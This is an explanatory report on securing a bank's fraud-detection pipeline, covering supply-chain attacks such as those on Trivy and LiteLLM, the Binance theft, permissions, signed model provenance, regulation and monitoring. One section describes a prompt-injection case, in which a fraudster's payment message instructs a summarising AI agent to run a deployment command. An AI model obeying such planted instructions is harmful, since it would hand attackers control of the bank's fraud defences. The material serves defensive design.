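In early 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities, and used it against its users. In late February, they exploited a badly configured script in Trivy's build system and stole a powerful credential. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used a surviving credential to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component. They also used an automated account called `aqua-bot` to start the project's release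 process, which published a malicious version of the scanner.

The Trivy team removed the malicious releases about three hours later, but on 22 March the attackers got in again and published more. Users might not have noticed, because the malware in the redirected component stole credentials before running the normal scan.

One victim was LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised again that October. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the March incident to three weaknesses: all build steps ran in one shared environment, that environment's variables held long-lived credentials for publishing the package, and the build installed Trivy without specifying an exact version. They say the compromised scanner read the publishing credentials, and the attackers used them to release two malicious versions, which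 stayed online for about 40 minutes.

The scanner needed to read LiteLLM's code but did not need permission to publish the package. If the illustrative bank ran Trivy in the same environment as its deployment script, the malware could have stolen the key used to set the detector's threshold. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company's new release system uses isolated environments, which should prevent a compromised scanner from reaching publishing credentials.

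The campaign didn't stop with LiteLLM. By late April it had reached the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden, according to Microsoft (2026).

### AI agents that run pipeline commands

A bank may give some of an engineer's work to an *AI agent*, a language model that can run commands and act on the results. With read-only access, the agent can find out why a training run failed. With more access, it can start another run or save a candidate model. If it also has the deployment key, it can promote that model and change the threshold.

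To do this work, the agent reads text that the bank didn't write, such as error messages and the documentation of outside packages. An attacker can hide instructions in such text, a technique called *prompt injection*. The model receives the bank's instructions and this material as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the bank.

Fraud detection is especially exposed to prompt injection because many transfers carry a short message from the sender. If an agent summarises flagged payments for investigators and can also run `bankml deploy`, a fraudster could make a small transfer with a message instructing the agent to run that command.

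Instructing the agent never to change the threshold would help prevent honest mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. If the agent ignores 99% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the agent's credential can't change the threshold, all 300 fail, even if the agent follows the malicious instructions. An agent that reads customers' messages should therefore have no deployment credential, and the bank can use a separate program for deployment that never sees those messages.

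The software around an agent can have flaws too. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines 529 known vulnerabilities in software for building and running language-model systems. More than four-fifths were familiar kinds, such as faulty access control and injection, so perfect model behavior wouldn't have prevented them.

Attackers can also use agents. ARMO, a security company, attributes the first Trivy breach to an autonomous AI agent. The agent could steal a powerful credential because a badly configured build script exposed it, a weakness that a human attacker could also have exploited.

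### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by combining stolen access, one of the company's own AI tools and a deployment permission. They did not attack a fraud model, but all three can exist around a bank's fraud detector.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) recounts the early stages of the hack from Binance's own report. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the hackers had already learned which employees developed its cryptocurrency wallets.

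In September, the hackers offered another engineer a job interview at a fake company. The test assignment contained malicious code that replaced one of the engineer's development tools with a version that took commands from the hackers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the interview, the tampered tool and the internal AI tool as the steps before the theft.

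The AI tool came into use on 20 October, when it helped the hackers reach two more engineers' computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said that this was the only new element and that the other steps were familiar, including reused credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission". His account is an outside expert's interpretation, but it fits the sequence of events Binance published.

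Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*. The June breach shows the limits of that remedy, since an attacker who loses access through old credentials still knows which employees are worth deceiving.

### Intruder or dishonest employee?

Suppose the bank's deployment log shows that an engineer's account raised the threshold to 0.95 at 02:14 and restored it at 02:24, but the engineer denies it. The table compares what investigators would typically find in three cases.

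| Evidence | Intruder on another computer | Intruder on the engineer's computer | Dishonest engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, command and time | As logged | As logged | As logged |
| Network address and device | Usually unfamiliar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Malware on the engineer's computer | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Approved request for the change | Usually none | Usually none | None, or one with a false reason |

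Investigators can often identify the first case from a good log, but they can't reliably tell the other two apart, because the same account sends the same command from the same machine. This is a realistic problem, since the Binance hackers worked through engineers' own computers. Investigators would need other evidence, such as an examination of the computer, building access records and the payments that went through during those ten minutes.

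Some log entries are also easy to forge. The tj-actions attackers disguised a code change as the work of a bot that routinely updates software. The Trivy attackers copied the author names, dates and descriptions of old changes. The copies lacked GitHub's digital signatures, and some were dated 2021 although they built on code from March 2026. A log is more trustworthy when the server records who logged in than when the user's software supplies a name.

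Audit logs can also omit important events. Unit 42 found that GitHub didn't log changes to version labels for customers on its free plan, and the attackers used such changes to spread their code.

AWS's command-line tool adds a session identifier to its requests, which can help connect commands from the same session. AWS's activity log stores the field that contains the identifier. But users have been able to turn the identifier off since July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026), so a missing identifier might indicate an intruder or just an engineer who prefers not to send it.

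If every deployment runs under a shared account such as `scheduler`, the log doesn't show who started it. If an AI agent's account ran the command, the agent may have been acting on an engineer's request or on an instruction hidden in a customer's message. To tell these cases apart, the bank has to record the request and the text the agent read, as well as the command.

The bank can restore the threshold and cancel the credential before it knows who was responsible, but it needs to know before it issues a new one. Otherwise, it could give the same power back to a dishonest engineer or to an intruder who has infected an honest engineer's computer.

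The engineer may also have a reason to hide what happened. Segal points out that someone who ran malicious code during a job interview can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who make such reports. Without that promise, an innocent engineer may delete the evidence that would have cleared them.

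## Access controls on data, models and commands

Before a bank issues an engineer a new credential, it should decide what that credential will allow. *Least privilege* means giving each person or process only the permissions needed for the task. *Separation of duties* means that one person or system makes a change and a different one approves it.

A bank can follow the principle of least privilege but neglect separation of duties, or the reverse. Suppose an analyst is responsible for the detector's threshold, and her account can only change that threshold. This satisfies least privilege, but she or a thief with her password can raise the threshold to 0.99 without anyone else's approval. At another bank, two engineers have to approve each other's deployments, but each of their accounts can also read every customer's payment history. That bank has separated the duties, but an intruder who takes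 over either account can copy the histories.

Least privilege is usually the easier place to start, because removing an unneeded permission doesn't slow anyone down. Some permissions are dangerous but necessary, and the bank has to divide those between people.

### Permissions at the illustrative bank

The table shows one way the illustrative bank could assign permissions. The bank's analysts include the investigators who record verdicts on flagged payments. A candidate model is one that the training job has saved but nobody has approved.

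| | Read data | Edit labels | Start training | Promote a model | Change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Cases assigned to them | Verdicts on those cases | No | No | Can propose |
| Data scientist | Training data without names or account numbers | No | Yes, for candidate models | Can propose | No |
| Training job | Training tables | No | No | No | No |
| Release system | No | No | No | Yes, once approved | Yes, once approved |
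| Scoring service | Features of the payment it is scoring | No | No | No | No |
| AI agent | Error messages and run records | No | Yes, with preset arguments | No | No |

People cannot promote a model or change the threshold directly. They propose the change, a manager from another team approves it, and the release system carries it out. The scheduler's only permission is to start the weekly training run with fixed arguments.

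Some of these permissions indirectly grant others. A data scientist who can edit the training code can make the training job do anything its account allows, so a colleague has to review changes to that code. The table is also accurate only if the bank saves its models in a format that can't contain code. If the bank uses pickle files, anyone who can save a candidate model could run code with the scoring service's permissions.

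The table does not list administrators, although they can change every entry in it. An administrator who can grant permissions without approval can give himself every permission in the table. The bank therefore needs a second administrator to approve changes to permissions, but small institutions may find it hard to staff this role.

The AI agent has few permissions because it reads text that outsiders can influence. Someone who hid an instruction in an error message could make it start pointless training runs, which would waste computing time but not affect the live detector. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, takes a similar approach in a framework for its examiners. It suggests classifying an agent's risk by what could go wrong and how much the bank lets the agent do, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. In the OCC's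 example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

### Which attack each control stops

The training job and the scoring service should run under separate *identities*, which are accounts that belong to programs instead of people. Attackers could put a credential stealer into a package that the training job uses, as happened with LiteLLM. If both programs share an account, the stolen credential gives access to live payments as well as training data. If they have separate accounts, it gives access only to the training tables and the candidate models, so the attackers could still corrupt the next model but couldn't change the one in use.

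Short-lived credentials protect against thieves who find a key some time after the bank used it. When the weekly deployment starts, the release system can prove to the bank's access service which job it is running and receive a credential that expires after 15 minutes. A thief who finds the credential in a log the next day can't use it, but malware already on the machine can use it before it expires. The bank should therefore run scanners and other third-party tools on a separate machine.

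Converting each argument into a date, a number or an approved name stops injection, and limiting the allowed values reduces the harm a valid command can do. If the release system accepts only thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85, an intruder can't set 0.95 even with a stolen approval.

Blocking outbound connections makes it harder for malicious code to send stolen data to its operators. The training job needs to reach only the feature store, the model registry and an internal copy of the approved Python packages. The credential stealer in LiteLLM would still have run with other connections blocked, but it couldn't have contacted its operators directly. Code that can write to the registry could still hide data in a saved model for an accomplice to collect.

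The bank should limit how many labels one person can change per day. If four investigators share its 6,790 flagged transfers, each handles about 80 per working day. A backdoor in 1% of a month's transfers requires altering 10,000 records, which would take a dishonest investigator 67 working days under a cap of 150 verdicts a day. The cap would not stop an attack that requires altering only ten records.

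Two other measures help against small numbers of false labels. If the bank assigns cases at random, a dishonest investigator receives on average only a quarter of an accomplice's flagged payments. The bank can also have a colleague repeat a random 10% of reviews that ended in a "legitimate" verdict. If an investigator records ten false verdicts, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that a colleague rechecks at least one. At five minutes each, rechecking about 500 cases a month takes about 42 hours. The colleague must not see the original verdict, or they may simply agree with it.

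Two-person approval stops an intruder with one stolen account or a dishonest employee acting alone from promoting a model or changing the threshold. It works less well if the intruder has reached several people's computers, as the Binance hackers did, because the intruder may then both request and approve a change. Requiring the approver to touch a physical security key makes this harder. But an intruder could still trick the approver into confirming the wrong change, so the release system should display exactly what will change on a screen that the requester's computer doesn't control.

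The approver also needs enough information to object. A request labelled "weekly deployment" gives little reason to look closer. If the request showed that a new threshold of 0.95 would cut alerts from 6,790 a month to 1,800, most approvers would ask why.

### From recorded inputs to a signed model

*Provenance* is a verifiable record of the data, code and process that produced a model artifact. It relies on *hashes*, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes its hash, and modern hashing methods have no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

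For the model from the earlier training command, the record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
model file       candidate-47      hash 8c1e...
training table   transfers-2026    hash 41fb...
package list     approved          hash e07d...
training code    version 212
labels until     2026-10-31
features         weekly
fraud weight     100
validation       on
started by       scheduler
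```

The bank creates and uses the record in six steps:

1. Before training starts, the platform that runs the job saves a fixed copy of the training table and records its hash, along with the code version, the packages and every argument of the command.
2. The job trains the model and saves the file. The platform computes the file's hash and adds it to the record.
3. A separate signing service signs the record with a private key that it never gives to other programs. The release system and the scoring service hold only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.
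4. A validation job tests the model on data that the training job didn't use, and the signing service signs the results together with the model's hash.
5. The approver reviews the record and the results, then approves that particular hash along with a threshold, a version of the feature store and the share of traffic the model will receive. The signing service signs this approval too.
6. At deployment, the release system computes the file's hash again, compares it with the approved one and checks all the signatures. The scoring service repeats the check on its own copy of the file just before loading it.

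The platform writes the record because a record written by the training code might be false. If the training job held the private key, a malicious package inside the job could sign a false record for any model.

Approving a hash instead of a name stops the kind of swap that the tj-actions attackers made with version labels. Someone with access to the registry could save another file under the name candidate-47, but its hash wouldn't match the approved one.

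The threshold belongs in the signed approval because it isn't part of the model file. A scoring service that accepts only signed settings would reject a threshold that an intruder had raised.

The release system also has to check what the record contains, since a bad record can still have a valid signature. It can reject a model whose training run had validation switched off or used an unapproved code version. It can also reject models more than a few weeks old, so that nobody can restore an old one whose weaknesses they know.

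### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the data were clean. Suppose an investigator marks ten of an accomplice's fraudulent payments as legitimate on Friday. On Sunday night the platform hashes a table that already contains the false labels, the job trains on it, and every later check succeeds. The checks would also succeed if malware altered the model inside the training job, before the platform hashed it.

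Provenance becomes more useful once the bank discovers the false labels, because the bank can look up which training tables contained them and which models were trained on those tables. Without the record, it would have to guess when its models were last sound. At a bank that retrains weekly, a label that goes uncorrected for half a year can affect 26 models. The bank has to replace the live one and remove the others from the list of versions it might restore. It can then correct the ten labels and retrain with the recorded code and settings, which also shows how much difference the labels made.

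### Urgent changes during a fraud wave

All these approvals can delay the response to new fraud. Suppose a new scam adds 50 missed frauds a day at the illustrative bank, averaging €500 each, so that customers lose €25,000 a day. If the only available approver left at six on Friday evening and came back at nine on Monday morning, customers would lose about €66,000 during the wait.

Even without approvals, retraining is seldom the quickest response to a new scam, because fraud labels arrive late. A hand-written blocking rule or a lower threshold can work the same day, so a bank needs fast approval for those changes more than for new models.

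A bank can agree in advance on which urgent changes one person may make alone. For instance, it could allow the analyst on duty to lower the decision threshold as far as 0.70 or add a blocking rule from a prepared list. The release system would make the change at once, notify a second person, and restore the old setting after 24 hours unless someone had approved an extension through the normal process.

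These emergency powers should only let the analyst stop more payments. An intruder who stole them could attack availability by inconveniencing customers and overloading investigators, but couldn't release a fraudulent payment. The limit of 0.70 and the 24-hour expiry contain the disruption. Raising the threshold would still need two people, even if investigators were overwhelmed, because an intruder could use that change to get fraudulent payments through.

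A new model is harder to treat this way because it may score some payments higher and others lower. The bank could run it beside the old model for a few days and release a payment only if both accept it. The new model could then stop additional frauds, but even a poisoned one couldn't release a payment that the old model would have stopped. False alarms would increase, and would double if the two models had equal error rates and never made the same mistake.

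Staff may come to prefer the emergency route because it's easier. A bank that uses it every week has in effect stopped requiring approval, so someone should review each use afterwards to check whether it was necessary. Keeping a second approver on call at weekends would also remove much of the need for the emergency route.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act don't apply to a bank's fraud model. They cover "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the act lists by use. Point 5(b) of that list, in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A detector that only scores payments would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it doesn't evaluate creditworthiness.

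The exception matters for systems that also play a part in lending. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), fraud detection must be a system's main intended use for the exception to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a narrow reading. But the draft is fairly generous about later use in lending, because a fraud system stays outside the high-risk category even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. The exception doesn't cover systems for detecting money laundering, but these are usually outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

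The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. The act classes a bank's credit-scoring model as high-risk but not its fraud detector, so EU law will name these attacks in its requirements for the former but not the latter.

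### DORA's rules on changes and access

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets the binding EU rules for the detector. It covers computer systems of every kind and has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. A 2024 EU regulation sets out the details and takes account of each firm's size and risk.

Several of its requirements match controls described above. Firms must keep live systems separate from development and testing, and must consider accounts, data and connections when separating them. They must protect cryptographic keys from creation to destruction and be able to replace compromised keys. These requirements would cover the key that signs models. For systems that support critical or important functions, firms must scan for vulnerabilities at least weekly and track the open-source libraries in use.

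Firms may test in the live environment only with a stated reason, a time limit and approval. A bank that sends 10% of real transfers to a new model is probably testing in the live environment, even if its engineers consider this an ordinary deployment.

The rule closest to two-person approval is the European Union's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024). It covers all changes to software, systems or "security parameters", and requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. Two engineers on the same team who approve each other's deployments have two-person approval but might not satisfy this article. The article allows emergency changes if the firm has adequate safeguards and, after each change, documents, reassesses and approves it.

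Article 21 of the same regulation requires firms to assign access rights by least privilege and to separate duties so that no one holds a combination of rights they could use to get around controls. Under that rule, a firm would find it hard to defend an account that could both edit labels and promote models.

### PCI DSS for card payments

Companies that store, process or transmit payment card data also have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose through contracts and which isn't a law. A detector for bank transfers, which identifies accounts by IBAN, would normally be outside the standard's scope, but a card issuer's training tables fall within it if they contain full card numbers.

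Version 4.0.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), published in 2024, requires least privilege, meaning that people's and programs' accounts have only the access they need. Changes to live systems need a documented reason, testing, approval and a way to reverse them. Companies must also separate the roles of people who work on live and test systems, and may not use real card numbers in a test environment unless they protect it like a live one. A card issuer whose data scientists experiment on real transactions must therefore either remove the card numbers or secure the experimental environment like a live system.

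One requirement forbids storing the password for a program's account in a script or configuration file if a person could also log in with that account. It applies almost directly to the scripts that run training and deployment commands.

### US guidance after SR 11-7

US banks organised their oversight of models around SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011, until the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version of the new guidance is numbered SR 26-2.

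The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes new guidance on how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. They still have general duties to operate safely and protect customers' information.

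The definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The definition therefore covers the scoring model but probably not the blocking rules used alongside it. The threshold is harder to classify, because it is a fixed number but determines how the bank acts on the model's scores. A bank that supervised only what meets the definition could validate its model every year without ever checking who had changed the rules.

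The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask how banks test and monitor such systems. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was in practice a rule, although it was labeled guidance.

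The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with the examiner framework quoted above. It covers fraud detection and payments, among other uses of "super intelligence", the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document who can invoke an agent, what data it can reach and what actions it can take. The framework also suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface. Like the April guidance, it sets no enforceable requirements.

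### Where the rules reach pipeline commands

Most of these texts cover software, systems and data in general, so a bank has to work out how they apply to a command such as `bankml deploy`. The table gives a reasonable interpretation for each action.

| Action | Closest requirement | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | DORA on separate environments and tracked libraries | By implication, as the training job is software that uses libraries |
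| Edit labels | DORA on access rights and data integrity | By implication, as labels are data |
| Promote a model | DORA on independent approval of changes | By implication, but strongly, since a new model changes a live system |
| Change the threshold | DORA on independent approval of changes | By implication, and open to dispute if the bank treats the threshold as a business setting |
| Store a login password in a deployment script | PCI DSS ban on passwords in scripts | Directly, for systems within its scope |
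| Let an AI agent run commands | OCC examiner framework | Directly, but without binding force |

The threshold is the setting an intruder could exploit fastest, and also the one where the need for independent approval is least clear. A bank can settle this by explicitly requiring independent approval in its change policy for threshold changes, model promotions and bulk edits to labels.

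## Monitoring, recovery and the size of the loss

Approval rules don't stop a fraudster who only submits payments, and they can fail against an intruder who controls several employees' computers. The loss from a successful attack depends largely on how long it continues before the bank notices.

### What a day of delay costs

Suppose an attack lowers the illustrative bank's recall from 90% to 60%. The detector then misses 800 of the month's 2,000 frauds instead of 200. At €500 each, the 600 additional frauds cost €300,000 a month, or about €10,000 a day. In general:

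extra loss = frauds per day × average value × fall in recall × days until the repair

If the bank discovers the attack after 45 days and repairs the damage at once, the extra loss is €450,000. If it does so after one day, the extra loss is €10,000.

This assumes that the number of frauds stays the same, which is optimistic because fraudsters whose payments go through will probably make more of them. If the extra loss started at €10,000 a day and doubled every 15 days, the total would reach about €1.5 million after 45 days.

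### Four kinds of monitoring

A bank can monitor the model's inputs, the model's behaviour, the outcomes that become known later, and the commands and permission changes that alter the pipeline.

| What the bank monitors | How soon a problem shows | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts, countries and missing features | Minutes to hours | A broken or altered feature store, a flood of similar payments | Frauds that resemble ordinary payments, false labels, a changed threshold |
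| Model behaviour, such as scores, alerts and test results | Minutes to days | A changed threshold, a swapped model, traffic sent to a weak model | Backdoors whose trigger is absent, mistakes confined to a few customers |
| Later outcomes, such as verdicts, complaints and random reviews | Days to months | Any attack whose victims complain or whose payments someone reviews | Thefts that nobody notices, frauds that a dishonest investigator clears |
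| Commands and permission changes | Seconds to minutes | A changed threshold, bulk label edits, new access rights | Evasion by outsiders, misuse that looks like someone's normal work |

The delays for the first three rows broadly follow *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), which compares ways of monitoring fraud and credit models before the true outcomes are known. Monitoring commands is the quickest way to catch an intruder who raises the threshold, but it doesn't catch a thief who shapes payments to look ordinary. That thief may remain undetected until a customer complains.

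### Telling an attack from ordinary change

According to Solozobov, the most common measure of changing data in finance is the *population stability index* (PSI). A bank divides payments into groups and compares each group's current share, a, with its earlier share, e. The index is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all groups, and banks typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift.

Fraud is usually too rare to change the PSI much. When the illustrative bank's recall falls to 60%, the share of transfers it flags falls from 0.679% to 0.619%. With transfers divided into two groups, flagged and accepted, the PSI is about 0.00006, less than one three-thousandth of the alarm level. The bank would lose €10,000 a day without triggering the alarm.

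More sensitive tests can flag changes that don't matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of payment amounts in two months. With a million payments in each month, any gap above about 0.23 percentage points is significant at the 1% level, so an ordinary holiday could trigger an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), from American Express, also describes limiting false alarms on very large datasets as extremely challenging when labels arrive late.

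The cause of even a large change can be unclear. A thousand first payments to one foreign bank could come from customers of a popular new shop or from thieves moving stolen money. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a drift detector during poisoning attacks on models for networks of connected devices. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of an attack. An attacker may also affect the monitor. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors, so a bank has to test its classifier and drift detector together.

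Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 online payments, training a simple model on the first 30 days and testing the monitors on five later 30-day periods. The monitors reacted in all five periods when he added noise to three features, but in none when he left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate. The second result was inevitable because the monitors used only features and scores, which relabelling didn't change. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the experiment compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same period, which a live bank doesn't have.

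The same ambiguity affects the bank's own alerts. When recall falls from 90% to 60%, investigators confirm 1,200 frauds a month instead of 1,800, and precision falls from 27% to 19%. But the bank would see almost the same figures if recall stayed at 90% and fraudsters attempted only 1,333 frauds a month. Until more evidence arrives, the bank can't tell whether its detection has seriously failed or fraud has fallen.

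Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a general version of this. For any set of payments a bank has just accepted, the available evidence cannot rule out that all of them are fraudulent or that none are, unless the bank assumes something about how the unknown labels relate to the known ones. In practice, the bank must assume a limit on how fast fraud can change.

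### Why measured recall looks healthy

To calculate recall, the bank needs to know how many frauds it missed, which it learns mostly from customers. Suppose investigators confirm every flagged fraud within a few days, while customers report 10% of the missed frauds within a week and 60% within 30 days (both percentages are invented). The table shows the recall the bank would measure for a month's payments at each age.

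| | One week after payment | 30 days after payment | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy detector | 1,800 / 1,820 = 99% | 1,800 / 1,920 = 94% | 90% |
| Weakened detector | 1,200 / 1,280 = 94% | 1,200 / 1,680 = 71% | 60% |

After a week, the weakened detector's measured recall is 94%, higher than the healthy detector's true recall. A report comparing this figure with a long-term average of 90% would show an improvement.

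The bank can avoid this mistake by comparing figures of the same age. A fall from 99% to 94% at one week is a clear warning, because early reports of missed frauds have risen from 20 to 80. If customers normally report 10% of missed frauds in the first week, 80 early reports suggest 800 missed frauds in all.

This estimate depends on customers reporting fraud at a steady speed. If fraudsters switched to scams that victims recognise more slowly, only 5% of victims might report the fraud in the first week. The bank would then receive 40 reports, estimate 400 missed frauds and put recall at 75% when it was 60%.

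### Test cases with known answers

*Seeded test cases* are transactions with known answers that the bank scores regularly to check that the live model still behaves as expected. The illustrative bank could keep 200 old frauds with fixed features and score them after each deployment. It could also choose five that score just above the threshold and send them through the live scoring service every minute, without moving any money. That would add 7,200 scores a day to the bank's roughly 33,000 real ones.

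If an intruder raised the threshold to 0.95, all five frauds would pass as legitimate and the bank would know within a minute, even if the intruder planned to restore the setting after ten minutes. If the intruder instead sent a random 10% of traffic to a model that approved every transaction, the chance of at least one wrong answer within ten minutes would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%.

These cases also help the bank tell whether the detector or the payments have changed. Their features stay fixed, so a different answer must come from the model, its settings or the software around it. If confirmed frauds fell by a third while every test case still passed, the bank could rule out a raised threshold and focus on what fraudsters were doing.

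The cases cover only types of fraud that the bank already knows, so they wouldn't reveal a new form of evasion. A backdoored model would also pass unless one of the cases happened to contain the trigger. Because the features are fixed, the cases can't reveal a corrupted feature store either. To detect that, the bank needs test accounts whose features the live system computes afresh.

An attacker who could read the test cases could write code that classified them correctly but approved other fraudulent transactions. The bank should therefore restrict access to the cases and replace some of them regularly. It also has to keep them out of the training data, because the next model could learn the answers.

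### A second model scoring the same traffic

A bank can run a second model alongside the live one and compare their scores, while only the live model affects payments. If last winter's model scores a transfer at 0.86 and this week's scores it at 0.40, an investigator can find out which is right.

Solozobov describes this method but didn't test it. Its main weakness is that two models trained on the same corrupted data may make the same mistake. The illustrative bank would do better to keep an old model, trained before the suspected attack, than to train two new ones to find poisoning. But the old model's outputs will differ from the new one's even without poisoning, because the bank retrains to correct outdated judgements. Both models may also fail against evasion, as the card-data experiment on transfer between models showed.

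In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate version, in which the second model learns to predict the live model's errors. They report that fraud labels at a payment network often take one to six months to arrive. They trained the live model, which used XGBoost, on two months of card transactions (over three million a month) and the second model on the third month. They then tracked both for six months without retraining.

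The share of fraud value that the XGBoost model caught fell by 55.6% between the first and sixth months, and false positives rose by 201%. The second model raised an alert in month four. An alert based on the XGBoost model's uncertainty followed in month five, and two statistical drift tests reacted in month six. On another dataset, of card accounts, the second model also raised its alert in month four, a month before the best alternatives.

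This evidence is useful because the payments and the decline were real, but the lead of one or two months may disappear in live use. The second model needed labels for the third month, and the experiment used them immediately, although the researchers say they could take up to six months to arrive. Their printed formula for the share of fraud value caught also requires the total value of actual fraud, which a bank wouldn't yet know.

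The estimates were also inaccurate. The second model estimated a fall of 34.1% on the transaction data, where the actual fall was 55.6%, and a fall of 51.3% on the account data, where it was 32.4%. A bank could use such a model to prompt an investigation, but shouldn't use its estimates to calculate losses. The experiment didn't include an attack, so it doesn't show how the method performs when someone tries to deceive both models.

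### Random review of accepted payments

Investigators can find missed frauds without waiting for complaints if they also review some payments that the detector accepted. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, warns that investigating only the most suspicious cases can lead an insurer to learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a probability proportional to their fraud score.

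A purely random sample would take the illustrative bank a lot of time to review. The bank accepts about 993,000 transfers a month, of which 200, or 0.02%, are normally fraudulent. If recall fell to 60%, the fraudulent share would rise to 0.08%, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about eight frauds instead of two. That difference would be noticeable, but at five minutes each the reviews would take 833 hours a month, more than the 570 hours investigators spend on flagged transfers.

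The bank can find more fraud in the same review time by taking most of the sample from payments that score just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 accepted transfers a month score between 0.60 and 0.80, and half of all missed frauds are among them. Reviewing a random 500 of these would take about 42 hours and find about five frauds in a normal month, or 20 after the fall in recall. The bank still needs a small sample from the lowest scores, because a fraud that uses a backdoor or is carefully designed to evade the model may score 0.05. Sampling payments in proportion to their score would also rarely pick up such frauds.

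Deng studied how many random reviews a bank needs before it can safely let a model approve payments without human review. He simulated reviews on historical data, including online payments, about 3.5% of which were fraudulent. When the bank reviewed 5% of payments at random, people had to handle 27.0% of all payments because there was too little evidence to automate more. At 10%, the share handled by people fell to 23.2%, but at 30% it rose to 37.6% because the random reviews took up so much time.

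His method adds a safety margin for how much the risk may have changed since the reviewed payments. In a stress test where the actual risk was slightly above the limit, the method without this margin wrongly approved automation in up to 99.96% of trials. A margin based on normal changes in fraud could fail in the same way during a sudden attack.

Reviewers can also get the answer wrong. If a criminal has persuaded a customer to pay a false invoice, the customer may assure the reviewer that the payment is genuine.

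A bank also lacks evidence about payments it blocks without a review. Stripe, a payment firm, tells merchants that they can't know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. In a talk listed by PyData, the company explained that if it trained only on payments it let through, the data would contain too few frauds and new models would "forget" how to detect them. A bank that calls customers about blocked payments avoids much of this problem.

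### An attack that averages hide

Somebody will eventually notice a fall in recall to 60%, because it affects hundreds of customers, but an attack on 30 customers is much harder to see. In the experiment by Paladini and colleagues, the attacker stole €186,700 in two months from 30 customers protected by XGBoost. If the same theft happened at the illustrative bank through 80 accepted payments, the bank would see 40 such payments a month, worth about €93,000 in total. The table leaves out the few attempts that the detector would flag.

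| Monthly figure | Normal | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 2,040 |
| Recall by number of frauds | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Precision | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Recall by value | 90% | 82% |
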